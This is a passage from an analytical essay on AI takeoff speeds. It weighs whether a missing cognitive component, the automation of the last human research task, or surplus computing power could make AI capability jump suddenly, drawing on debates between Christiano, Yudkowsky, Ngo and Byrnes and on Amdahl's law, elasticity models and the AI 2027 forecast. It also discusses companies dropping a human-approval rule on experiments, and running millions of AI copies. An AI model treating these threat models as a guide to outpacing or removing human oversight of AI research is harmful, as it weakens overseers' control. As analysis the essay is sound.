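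Size alone doesn't seem to be the missing component. If tripling brain size were enough to turn ape intelligence into human intelligence, a similar increase in an AI's size should also produce a large jump. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as its predecessor, and it was a clear improvement but not a new kind of mind. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and left no cities. AI Impacts notes that people with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the correlation is only about 0.2 to 0.3, so brain size accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The group adds that if extra hardware brought disproportionate gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they approached human-level AI.

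Christiano's main reply is that chimpanzees did not evolve to make technology, do science or build up culture, so he would not be surprised if simple changes could make them much better at all three. Natural selection could not favor culture for benefits that would only come later. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot. An ability that is not being optimized can change abruptly when some other change happens to affect it. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

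In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on this reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated the point with an imaginary student who spends years on physics, then turns to abstract algebra and learns it very quickly. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on something else. Someone who had studied algebra from the start would have improved gradually.

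Christiano concedes that a simple change with a large effect exists, but denies that AI developers would find it all at once. AI Impacts concludes from this that people who set out to produce human-like success could probably make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse.

Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had a different target but argued that there was still a sudden jump in capability. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and each has to be useful to the animal that carries it. In the transcript of their discussion, he told Christiano that if so many abilities arrived together by this route, there must be places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He said the path to humans did not pass through animals that generalised 95 per cent as well but had a tenth of the effect. He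 thought this reflected how the underlying mechanism works, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

This answer shows that the step is possible, which Christiano had already granted, but not that every route passes through it. Yudkowsky said that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, follows a somewhat smoother path. It memorises many shallow patterns, which gives AI another way into some fields. He still expected there to be a deeper kind of generality for AI to reach. In a separate exchange with Ngo, he argued that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts, and that people can picture the whole as one smooth curve only out of ignorance. But ignorance is also no reason to put a threshold in any particular place.

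### What culture explains

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, takes up the dispute in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* by asking why other animals have so little culture. He thinks chimpanzees have good general cognitive skills, such as memory and abstraction, and good social skills, but seriously lack the skills of language, imitation and teaching. He considers three possible explanations and gives a very rough probability that each is the most important:

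- Culture is of little use to animals until their other skills are nearly human (40 per cent).
- Culture would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour it (45 per cent).
- The skills that culture needs are too complex for other animals to evolve (15 per cent).

Christiano's argument fits the explanation that selection does not directly favour culture. Language is useful only if a speaker has a listener, and the listener may be deceived. Ngo doubts that this problem was impossible to overcome, since many animals have evolved to help their relatives, and language could have started within families. The other two explanations make a jump more likely, because an important skill would become useful, or possible to acquire, only once the rest was in place.

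Part of the argument that culture becomes useful abruptly concerns copying errors. If an animal copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of transmission lasts 1/(1−p) attempts on average. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99 per cent gives 100. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. It is easier to learn to catch a fish by watching than to learn to build a house that way, so the number of skills a group can pass on may grow gradually even if each skill has its own threshold.

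A small improvement in copying could have a large effect. Suppose each generation invents n new skills and keeps a fraction p of the old ones. The group's stock of skills then settles at n/(1−p), just as improvement per round settled at h/(1−k) in the earlier model of feedback. Now suppose that each existing skill also leads to 0.05 new ones per generation. If p is 0.94, the stock settles at 100n. If p is 0.96, it keeps growing by about 1 per cent a generation. A slight change in the brain that raised p from 0.94 to 0.96 would therefore start an endless accumulation of culture, although the stock would take about 1,700 years to double if a generation lasts 25 years. That growth is an explosion on the scale of six million years of evolution, but the people living through it would barely notice it.

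The historical record looks more like this than like a leap in individual ability. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for about 96 per cent of that time. Soares supports his view by observing that humans broke sharply from past trends in measures such as airspeed and altitude, but they did so with balloons and aircraft, hundreds of thousands of years after the species appeared. Chimpanzees do as well as people or better in some tests of working memory. Ngo also doubts that the basic algorithms of thought changed much after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, because the two species' brains are so alike.

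Chimpanzees raised among people learn some signs but never acquire full language, so culture can't be the whole explanation. Something in human biology makes accumulated culture possible. The evidence suggests that this biological difference was necessary for the Moon landing but far from sufficient, and that most of the visible change came from the slow accumulation of culture that followed.

For AI, much depends on whether language models have already passed the equivalent point. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks they have. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* includes his argument that humans leapt ahead because they removed one particular bottleneck, the inability to pass much knowledge to the next generation. Culture let them exploit an enormous opportunity that evolution had left unused. He sees no reason to infer from this that minds generally improve in sudden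 leaps. Language models can already absorb a large part of what people have written, so they don't have that bottleneck to remove.

Byrnes replies in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that Pope has explained only a third of what culture does. Knowledge grows when people generate and share ideas, select the ones that hold up, and keep building on those. Language models share ideas very well. If they still can't reliably select ideas and build on them, they may have an important part of the human advantage still to gain.

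### Would researchers overlook it for long?

Researchers might find something simple that evolution missed, but Ngo puts the chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems at only 30 per cent. AI researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) drew attention to their limits. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could transform the prospects of chimpanzees. Researchers do have humans as an example, but they haven't learned much from it about how human intelligence works.

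Machine learning may make this kind of oversight more likely. In most engineering, people design the details themselves, but an automatic process sets a neural network's billions of parameters. The designers hardly understand how these parameters work, so they have poor intuitions about what is missing. They may also train for what is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. In that case, trying to build useful AI would not guarantee that it steadily becomes more useful, and developers could repeat some of evolution's mistakes for similar reasons.

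Shah did not find this convincing. Even if developers are clumsy, he expected usefulness to grow continuously as long as they keep judging systems by how useful they are, which is a test evolution never applied. Ngo and Shah also disagreed about a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would advance much more smoothly than humans did, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

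The two probabilities in Ngo's essay show how little such reasoning can settle. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at culture. One commenter reasoned that Christiano's reply has an 85 per cent chance of failing, because it needs both this claim and the 30 per cent claim to be true. Another thought that if simple changes could work, this would instead support a sudden jump, because simple changes are the ones people are likely to find. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, explaining that the discussion had by then set aside most of the considerations that matter.

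He also gave a reason why progress might look smoother in AI than in nature. An animal has to manage everything itself, but people can fill in for whatever an AI lacks. Developers can still sell a system without long-term memory, for example, if a person keeps the records. This human help may hide how much difference the missing component would make.

### One algorithm or many pieces of knowledge

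In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson rejected the idea of a simple core. He argued that ability depends on a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and much less on clever overall designs. He was sympathetic to Cyc, a project that had been entering everyday facts into a computer by hand since the 1980s, on the theory that machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If he is right, no single addition can cause a leap, since each contributes only a small part of the total. A new design would also have to acquire its knowledge before it could compete.

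Language models support part of Yudkowsky's view and part of Hanson's. As Yudkowsky expected, general methods mattered. Cyc's method of entering knowledge by hand lost badly to a general training procedure that acquires far more than people could ever type in, and the same design handles law, programming and poetry. But the design is nearly useless without the content, which favours Hanson. A model trained on a few books learns little, and it takes trillions of words to produce the systems people use today.

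AI Impacts describes one version of the argument for a missing component: intelligence is a simple invention, so people will find it in a few steps, perhaps one, and each step will bring huge progress. Language models weaken this argument more than they help it, because they show that a learner with a simple design can become capable gradually, as it gets more data, more computing power and many small refinements. Even if Byrnes is right that another simple algorithm remains to be found, its abilities might still arrive gradually.

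Even if language models stop improving, the missing algorithm may not be close. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* said that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes himself guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

### Which abilities might still be missing

People often name continual learning and sample efficiency as the missing abilities. Continual learning means keeping and building on what one learns from experience, and sample efficiency means learning from few examples. Language models have poor sample efficiency during training. A child may hear about 100 million words by early adolescence, while leading models train on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. A trained model, however, can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so its sample efficiency depends on which kind of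 learning is measured.

Byrnes's example of continual learning is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. When people realise that a belief is wrong, they can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes mistakes from its textbooks. Writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Byrnes said that publicly available models did not learn in this way to any significant degree. They could build on ideas within their context window, the text a model can take in at once, but they needed more training to change permanently. He allowed that models might acquire the whole set of abilities within a year.

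Developers have so far supplied these abilities in parts. Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) in GPT-3 to more than a million by 2024, which lets a model build on much more of its earlier work. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 has a crude form of all three of Byrnes's ingredients, since it generates changes to a program, selects the ones that pass tests and keeps them in an archive. Live-SWE-agent learns on the job to some extent by building tools during a task. None of these systems makes lasting changes to the model based on what it learns, but each does some of what a continual learner would do, and none caused a leap in general capability.

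Selection has also improved unevenly. Byrnes notes that AI can teach itself mathematics when a program such as Lean verifies its formal proofs. No such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business. In those fields people rely on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas make sense and fit together. Discernment can improve with practice even when nothing supplies the right answer. The AI systems that achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker, so they had at least some discernment in mathematics. It is much harder to say how well that carries over to fields without clear answers.

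Gradual improvements in memory could still cross a threshold. When a neural network trains on new material, it tends to lose some of what it knew before. Continual learning is worthless until each update adds more knowledge than it destroys, after which the system can improve indefinitely. But the model of culture applies here too. As losses shrink from 10 per cent per update to 5 and then 1, the stock of retained knowledge grows from 10 times what an update adds to 20 times and then 100. Developers would see the benefit growing well before the losses disappeared.

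### Whether a component could arrive whole

Byrnes describes the missing component specifically enough for researchers to recognise it. They could check whether a new algorithm learns from scratch, without imitating text, and reaches adult human ability on hardware that fits under a desk. Soares describes a result but leaves open what would produce it. Reflection, the component in the third account, is also specific enough, but AI already has a good deal of it.

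Byrnes also gives a plausible reason for the delay. The brain shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists, and decades of research show that it is hard to find. How much finding it would increase AI capability is less certain. Humans had the same brains for hundreds of thousands of years before culture made them powerful, although a machine might need far less time because it could read what people have already written.

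Byrnes's argument is weakest on partial versions of the missing component. He argues that even if mediocre AGI spread around the world for several years, a later and much better system could still overpower it, and that if there were three or five steps to superintelligence, at least one would still be enormous. That is right for so few steps. If the whole gap were a thousandfold on some agreed scale, two equal steps would be about thirty-two-fold each and five would be fourfold, but fifty would be only 15 per cent each. Byrnes finds such gradual progress implausible because he thinks nothing useful lies between a failed brain-like learner and a superhuman one. That view depends on the learner getting no help from imitation. If developers can attach a half-working version to a language model and get a better product, they will sell it, and the next version will have less of a gap to close.

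## Removing the last human step from AI research

Even if AI already has every vital component, its progress could jump when it takes over the last research task that people still do. A project moves no faster than its slowest necessary step. If AI does everything else in minutes but a person still has to choose the next experiment, the AI will spend most of its time waiting. The last enabling change would then be whatever lets the AI make that choice itself.

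Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* suggests that a laboratory with AI that can fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that these AI workers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year if they did AI research.

### The arithmetic of the last step

Suppose a research project consists of steps that follow one another, and AI does its steps 1,000 times as fast as people. If AI takes over a share f of the original work time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

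1 / ((1 − f) + f/1,000)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of original work time automated | Speed of research (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |
| 99.99% | 909 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI does 99 per cent of the work in a tenth of a day, people still need a whole day for the rest, which is 91 per cent of the total time. Automating that last 1 per cent cuts the project from 1.1 days to a tenth of a day, making it 11 times faster. By comparison, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed.

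The gain from automating the last human step depends on how fast AI works. If AI works s times as fast as people and a share u of the original work is left, automating that share multiplies the speed of research by 1 + (s − 1)u. If AI were only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1 per cent of the work would add 9 per cent to that speed.

Once 99 per cent of the work is automated, research already runs at 91 times its old pace and makes a year's worth of human progress in four days. Automating the rest would make it 11 times faster again, which is an enormous acceleration, but the systems that came before would already be powerful. The final step would be unexpected only if a single system took over a large part of the work at once. Going from 50 to 100 per cent in one step would make research 500 times faster. But a system that could suddenly do so many different tasks would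 have gained some new general ability, and any explanation of the jump would have to account for that ability.

Removing the last person also speeds up research but does not directly raise capability. A month at eleven times the previous pace brings eleven months' worth of progress, which puts AI ten months ahead of its trend.

### Are people a bottleneck at the end?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that just before people leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly. This seems to contradict the arithmetic, in which the last remaining human work takes up nearly all the time. Which is right depends on how the work is organised.

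Christiano's claim holds if people can move to the tasks that remain. In the 100-day project, suppose AI replaces staff on the earlier steps and they move to the final one-day step. If ten times as many people finish that step in a tenth of a day, research runs at about 500 times its original speed, and automating the step only doubles that. With a hundred times as many people, automating it adds about 9 per cent. Adding people works for tasks that a group can divide, such as checking a long list of results. But ten people can't make a single decision ten times as fast, and good programmers may be poor at choosing what to study.

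It also holds if automation advances in small steps. Cutting the human share from 1 per cent to half a per cent raises the speed from 91 to 167, and every further halving multiplies it by less than two. A tool that helps people do their remaining work twice as fast has the same effect as halving their share. Developers would have a strong incentive to look for these savings, since nearly all of a project's time would be spent waiting for people.

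Christiano's case is strongest where AI can already do the last task, even if badly. Suppose an AI picks experiments so poorly that each brings only a tenth as much progress as one chosen by a person. Research without people would then run at 100 times the old pace, compared with 91 times with them. A developer who wanted speed would remove the people once the AI's choices were about 9 per cent as good as theirs. The pace wouldn't jump at that moment, but would climb towards 1,000 times as the AI's judgement improved. This argument doesn't apply if poor work at the last step is worthless, or if experiments are so scarce that the laboratory can't waste them.

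Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this issue was "not very relevant to my whole worldview in the first place", so the best-known defender of a sudden jump doesn't rely on the last human step. He also objected that Christiano's description doesn't fit how machines overtook people at Go or how cars replaced horses, since horses never made a modest contribution to a car's output.

In both of his examples, a new system replaced the whole old process instead of taking over its steps one by one. The equivalent in AI research would be a system that did research in its own way and never worked as part of a human team. Chess supports Christiano's view better. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, strong players working with programs could still do better than programs alone.

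A rule might also keep people in the process. A company could require a person to approve every experiment, even though its AI could make the decision just as well. If the company dropped the rule, the delay from waiting for approval would disappear all at once. This resembles the one case in which Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely.

### How weak links limit the whole

Real research is more flexible than a fixed series of steps, because a laboratory can often make up for less of one thing by doing more of another. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of one input rises by 1 per cent relative to another, firms reduce their use of it by about σ per cent relative to the other. When σ is close to 0, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. At any value below 1, the scarcer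 input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) uses this idea to model automation. In the model, people do some tasks and machines do the rest. Because σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do become weak links. Similarly, as machines made farming and manufacturing more productive, their products became cheaper and their share of the economy shrank, so growth came to depend more on services that were harder to improve. The paper concludes that growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and that weak links in research can prevent explosive growth.

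Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this kind of model to AI research. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, and α (alpha) the share of tasks that AI can do. Research output is then

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula applies as long as each automated task gets more labour than each task done by people. Even with unlimited AI labour, output can't exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)). Automating another task raises this limit because people can concentrate on fewer tasks, but it also spreads the AI labour more thinly.

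The formula shows when the last step matters. Suppose a laboratory has AI labour worth 1,000 times its human staff:

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Output with 90% of tasks automated | With 99% | With 100% | Gain from the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 22 | 450 | 1,000 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 93 | 926 | 1,000 | 1.08 times |

Automating the last 1 per cent of tasks makes a dramatic difference only if research needs its tasks in almost fixed proportions. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, extra AI work on other tasks makes up for nearly all of what people can't get done, so the big acceleration comes before the last tasks are automated.

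Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a central value for σ but allows a range of 0 to 0.83. Other models of growth driven by AI use 0.5 to 0.67. These figures are based on how easily machines have replaced labour across whole economies, so they are weak evidence about AI laboratories. Nobody has measured σ between the individual tasks of AI research.

### Acceleration without a last step

Aghion and colleagues show that weak links don't have to stop growth. An economy can grow at a steady exponential rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so that the share left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

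Tadepalli finds that AI progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware even if people always remain part of the process. This requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink quickly enough, and AI labour to become more efficient quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people end up limiting the pace of research. Automating more tasks without improving efficiency spreads a fixed amount of AI labour across more and more work.

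Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI would need about 22 months to go from doing 99 per cent of the work to doing 99.99 per cent. Faster research could shorten this period, but the change would still happen in a series of steps. The estimate assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI, which is doubtful, because a five-minute decision about what to study may be harder to automate than a week of programming.

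Tadepalli then ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a probability, because the data are too poor to support one. In 80 per cent of the combinations, the efficiency of AI labour limited progress more than the tasks left to people did. For a policymaker worried about an explosion, the last human task may therefore be the wrong thing to watch. But the human share never reaches zero in the model, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over every task.

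Some economists expect weak links to hold growth back for longer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In an early abstract of *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), posted on Marginal Revolution the same year, Jones and Tonetti estimate that this acceleration will make the economy's output only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

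These figures don't carry over directly to AI research, because much of that research happens on computers, while an economy includes a lot of physical work, such as building and nursing. AI research could lose most of its human weak links decades before the economy does.

### Waiting for experiments

Once human labour no longer limits the pace of AI research, something else may. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several other possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed to train models, run AI researchers and carry out experiments. Experiments are a particular concern because laboratories test ideas by training models with them, which takes time on expensive chips however clever the researcher is.

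Suppose, in the earlier example, that 5 per cent of the project's original time went on waiting for experiments to run, and that AI can't shorten the wait. If humans still do the work that took 1 per cent of the original time and AI does the rest, research runs at 16 times its old speed. Automating the human work raises this to 20 times, a gain of about 20 per cent. Without the wait, the same step multiplied the speed by 11.

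Researchers might make up for scarce computing power by designing experiments more carefully, or by learning as much from small experiments as others learn from large ones. How far they can do so depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model what happens once AI can replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate as long as the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

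They estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. The basic equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where K is computing power for research, H the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of computing power. This version gave a σ of 2.58, so computing power and labour looked easy to substitute.

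The other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models kept growing, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions. The same data therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on what counts as an experiment.

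The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

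The higher estimate isn't secure either. Using only the years from 2020 onwards lowered it to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowered it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold for whether an explosion is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which reviews the wider debate, still calls the evidence on computing power mixed.

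Much depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this fixed advantage only raises the limit. To get past it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. More efficient algorithms alone don't help, because they equally stretch the computing power for experiments and for the largest models.

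The argument for a last-step jump therefore depends on two assumptions that are in tension. One is that nothing else can replace the remaining human work, so removing the last person makes a large difference. The other is that AI labour is a good substitute for computing power, so a shortage of computing power doesn't immediately limit research again. Both could be true, since choosing a research direction and running an experiment are different kinds of work, but a defender would have to show why substitution is so hard in the first case and so easy in the second.

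### Davidson's models of automation

In an influential 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the researcher Tom Davidson tried to combine all this in one model. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. He expected superintelligence to follow within one to twelve months.

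In the model, AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Davidson thought an AI able to do every task might need from ten to a billion times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, most likely about 10,000 times as much. Automating each task speeds up research on software and chips, so the next task can be automated sooner. More capable AI also attracts more investment.

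Davidson allowed for weak links by setting σ at about 0.67. In Tadepalli's formula, this value would permit up to a thousandfold acceleration with 90 per cent of tasks automated, so most of the speed-up could come well before full automation. Progress in Davidson's model does not jump when the last task is automated, but around that time AI advances more in two years than it would in decades at its normal pace.

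The review gives an example of why full automation would matter so much. Suppose that by the time AI can do everything, doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 4 million years of one researcher's work. Even if only a tenth of the computing power used to train such an AI went to software research, it could run about 100 million copies. The review estimates that the first doubling would take about a month, though dividing 4 million years of work among 100 million copies gives about two weeks. Both figures assume that 100 million copies can usefully work at once and that none has to wait for chips.

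The report is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast. It put full automation in about 2043 and assumed that investors would start taking AI seriously around 2034, though in 2023 the reviewer already thought that date was much too late. The acceleration persisted under many changes to the model's assumptions, but it disappeared under the "conservative" settings, if bottlenecks were severe, or if extra researchers mostly got in each other's way.

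Davidson's later work concentrates on what happens once people no longer do AI research. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth assumed that AI does all of it and asked whether progress would then accelerate on fixed hardware, which depends on the returns to research. This simplification is sensible for studying the explosion itself, but the analysis starts after the last human step has been removed. Tadepalli prefers to ask how quickly automation is advancing, because researchers can measure that now. In a 2026 study of feedback between AI research and the rest of the economy, Davidson and other colleagues also modelled how quickly tasks would have to pass to AI.

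### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, divides the process into milestones. For each one, its authors estimated how much faster AI research would go than if people worked without AI:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the programming in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | 5 times |
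| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work in AI research, including choosing experiments | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human researchers | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, far better than the best people | 2,000 times |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The speeds are informed guesses, and nobody has yet seen a system that could test those for the later stages.

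The forecast's estimate that superhuman coders would make overall progress only five times as fast already allows for bottlenecks in the parts of research other than programming. By the forecast's definition, a company could run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much programming.

In *AI 2027*, AI takes over the last human step in research between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, which multiplies the speed of progress by five. After people have stopped contributing, the next two milestones multiply it by a further ten and then eight. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from AI becoming better than people at research, especially at judging which ideas are worth trying. Tadepalli acknowledges that models based on the share of automated tasks leave out an explosion driven by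 such superhuman judgement.

The revised model behind the scenario, from the end of 2025, puts the full automation of programming about three years later than the earlier model did, mostly because it assumes AI will speed up research less before that point. The revision moves the forecast towards a later and somewhat more abrupt acceleration, since more of the speed-up has to come at the end if partial automation helps less than previously thought.

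### How the last human step fares on the four requirements

In general terms, the last enabling change would be AI taking over whichever research task people still do. Checking whether this has happened is difficult because there is no public list of every task in AI research. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has divided its own research into 378 categories of work and rated how far AI has automated each, but the company has published only the totals. Outsiders can't tell which tasks are left or how long they delay the rest of the research.

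The change comes late because people will keep doing the tasks that AI finds hardest. But this doesn't show whether AI will take over the last task a few weeks or many years after the one before it. A long gap would give people time to find ways around the delay.

Automating the last task can have a large effect, but only if AI is already far faster than people at everything else, no other work can substitute for the human contribution, and computing power doesn't become the next bottleneck. Even then, the elevenfold gain in the arithmetic comes after a ninetyfold gain that would have been obvious.

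The biggest problem with the argument for a sudden jump is that a laboratory can get part of the gain before it removes the last human step. If it spends most of its time waiting for people, it can give them better tools, assign more staff to the task or accept worse decisions from an AI. The argument is strongest for a step that can't be done partly or badly, such as an approval that a company requires and then stops requiring.

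## Putting idle computing power and existing knowledge to use

Although a shortage of human decisions or of chips for experiments slows AI research, a surplus of computing power or recorded knowledge could speed it up. If the world already has far more of either than AI can use well, a modest change in software could put all of it to work at once. The last enabling change could then be small, because people would already have built everything else it needed.

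Bostrom called such a surplus an overhang. A hardware overhang exists if, when someone writes human-level software, existing computers could run it very fast or in very many copies. A content overhang exists if a system that learns to read with understanding can take in most of what people have written. Either would make recalcitrance low for a while, since the system would improve a great deal with little further research.

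Something like this has already happened once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) lists what was in place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and such chips are also good for training language models. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

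This growth averaged about fivefold a year, which is extremely fast, but it took more than four years, and companies released many models during that time. Much of the overhang consisted of factories that could make AI chips but had not yet made them. A sudden jump would need a surplus that software could start using within days.

### One training run, many copies

The copying argument starts from the fact that training a model takes much more computing power than running it. Whoever has enough chips to train the first human-level system can therefore run many copies of it as soon as training ends.

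Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as generating one. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days. If the same chips then ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, they would generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 330 billion a day. The size of the model makes no difference, because a larger model takes proportionally more calculation per token both to train and to run.

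Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into human work in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the chips in the example would do the work of 1.4 million people. The second uses METR's software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so the same chips would do the work of only 40,000 to 400,000 people.

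Epoch AI applied both conversions to OpenAI as of autumn 2025. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and used 44 per cent of it to run models, which generated around 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's central estimate is that this output equals 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. If OpenAI had stopped all training and experiments and used those chips to run models, it would have gained about 9 million more digital workers.

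These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, and the count depends heavily on the method. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of what a human brain uses gives about 100,000 workers, a seventieth as many. Even that is about ten times the number of people the leading AI companies employ between them, which is around 10,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 one company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies, thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6 per cent of its computing power.

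### The hardware already has an occupant

AI Impacts thinks the copying argument rests on a confusion. Nearly every product takes much more effort to develop than to reproduce, and software is especially easy to copy. If that were enough to cause a jump, nearly every new product would cause one. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse one, so the improvement is small.

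In this reply, the number of copies does not affect the percentage gain in output. If a new AI does 5 per cent more work than the one it replaces, replacing every copy raises total output by 5 per cent, whether there is one copy or 7 million.

A more elaborate version of the argument also counts the computing power needed to search for a workable design, which may be far more than training needs. By the time anyone has enough for the search, there would be plenty of hardware to run the result. AI Impacts gives the same answer, though it thinks it is more likely in this case to have missed a stronger form of the argument. It also concedes that human-level software, if developed now, might spread quickly to a great deal of hardware and cause a discontinuity, but such software would already be a jump. AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could start a jump, though it could enlarge one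 that has another cause.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom's hardware overhang also requires researchers with a promising AI to leave available chips unused.

Recent models fit this picture. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many test results, GPT-5 scored about 152 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 160 the following April, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). By September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. A company that replaces its best model several times in 13 months rarely has hardware ready for a system far better than the one it already runs.

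### When the previous system was no use

The audio player is a poor comparison if no earlier AI could do the task at all. Copying the first AI that can do it would then take AI's output on that task from nothing to the work of millions of people.

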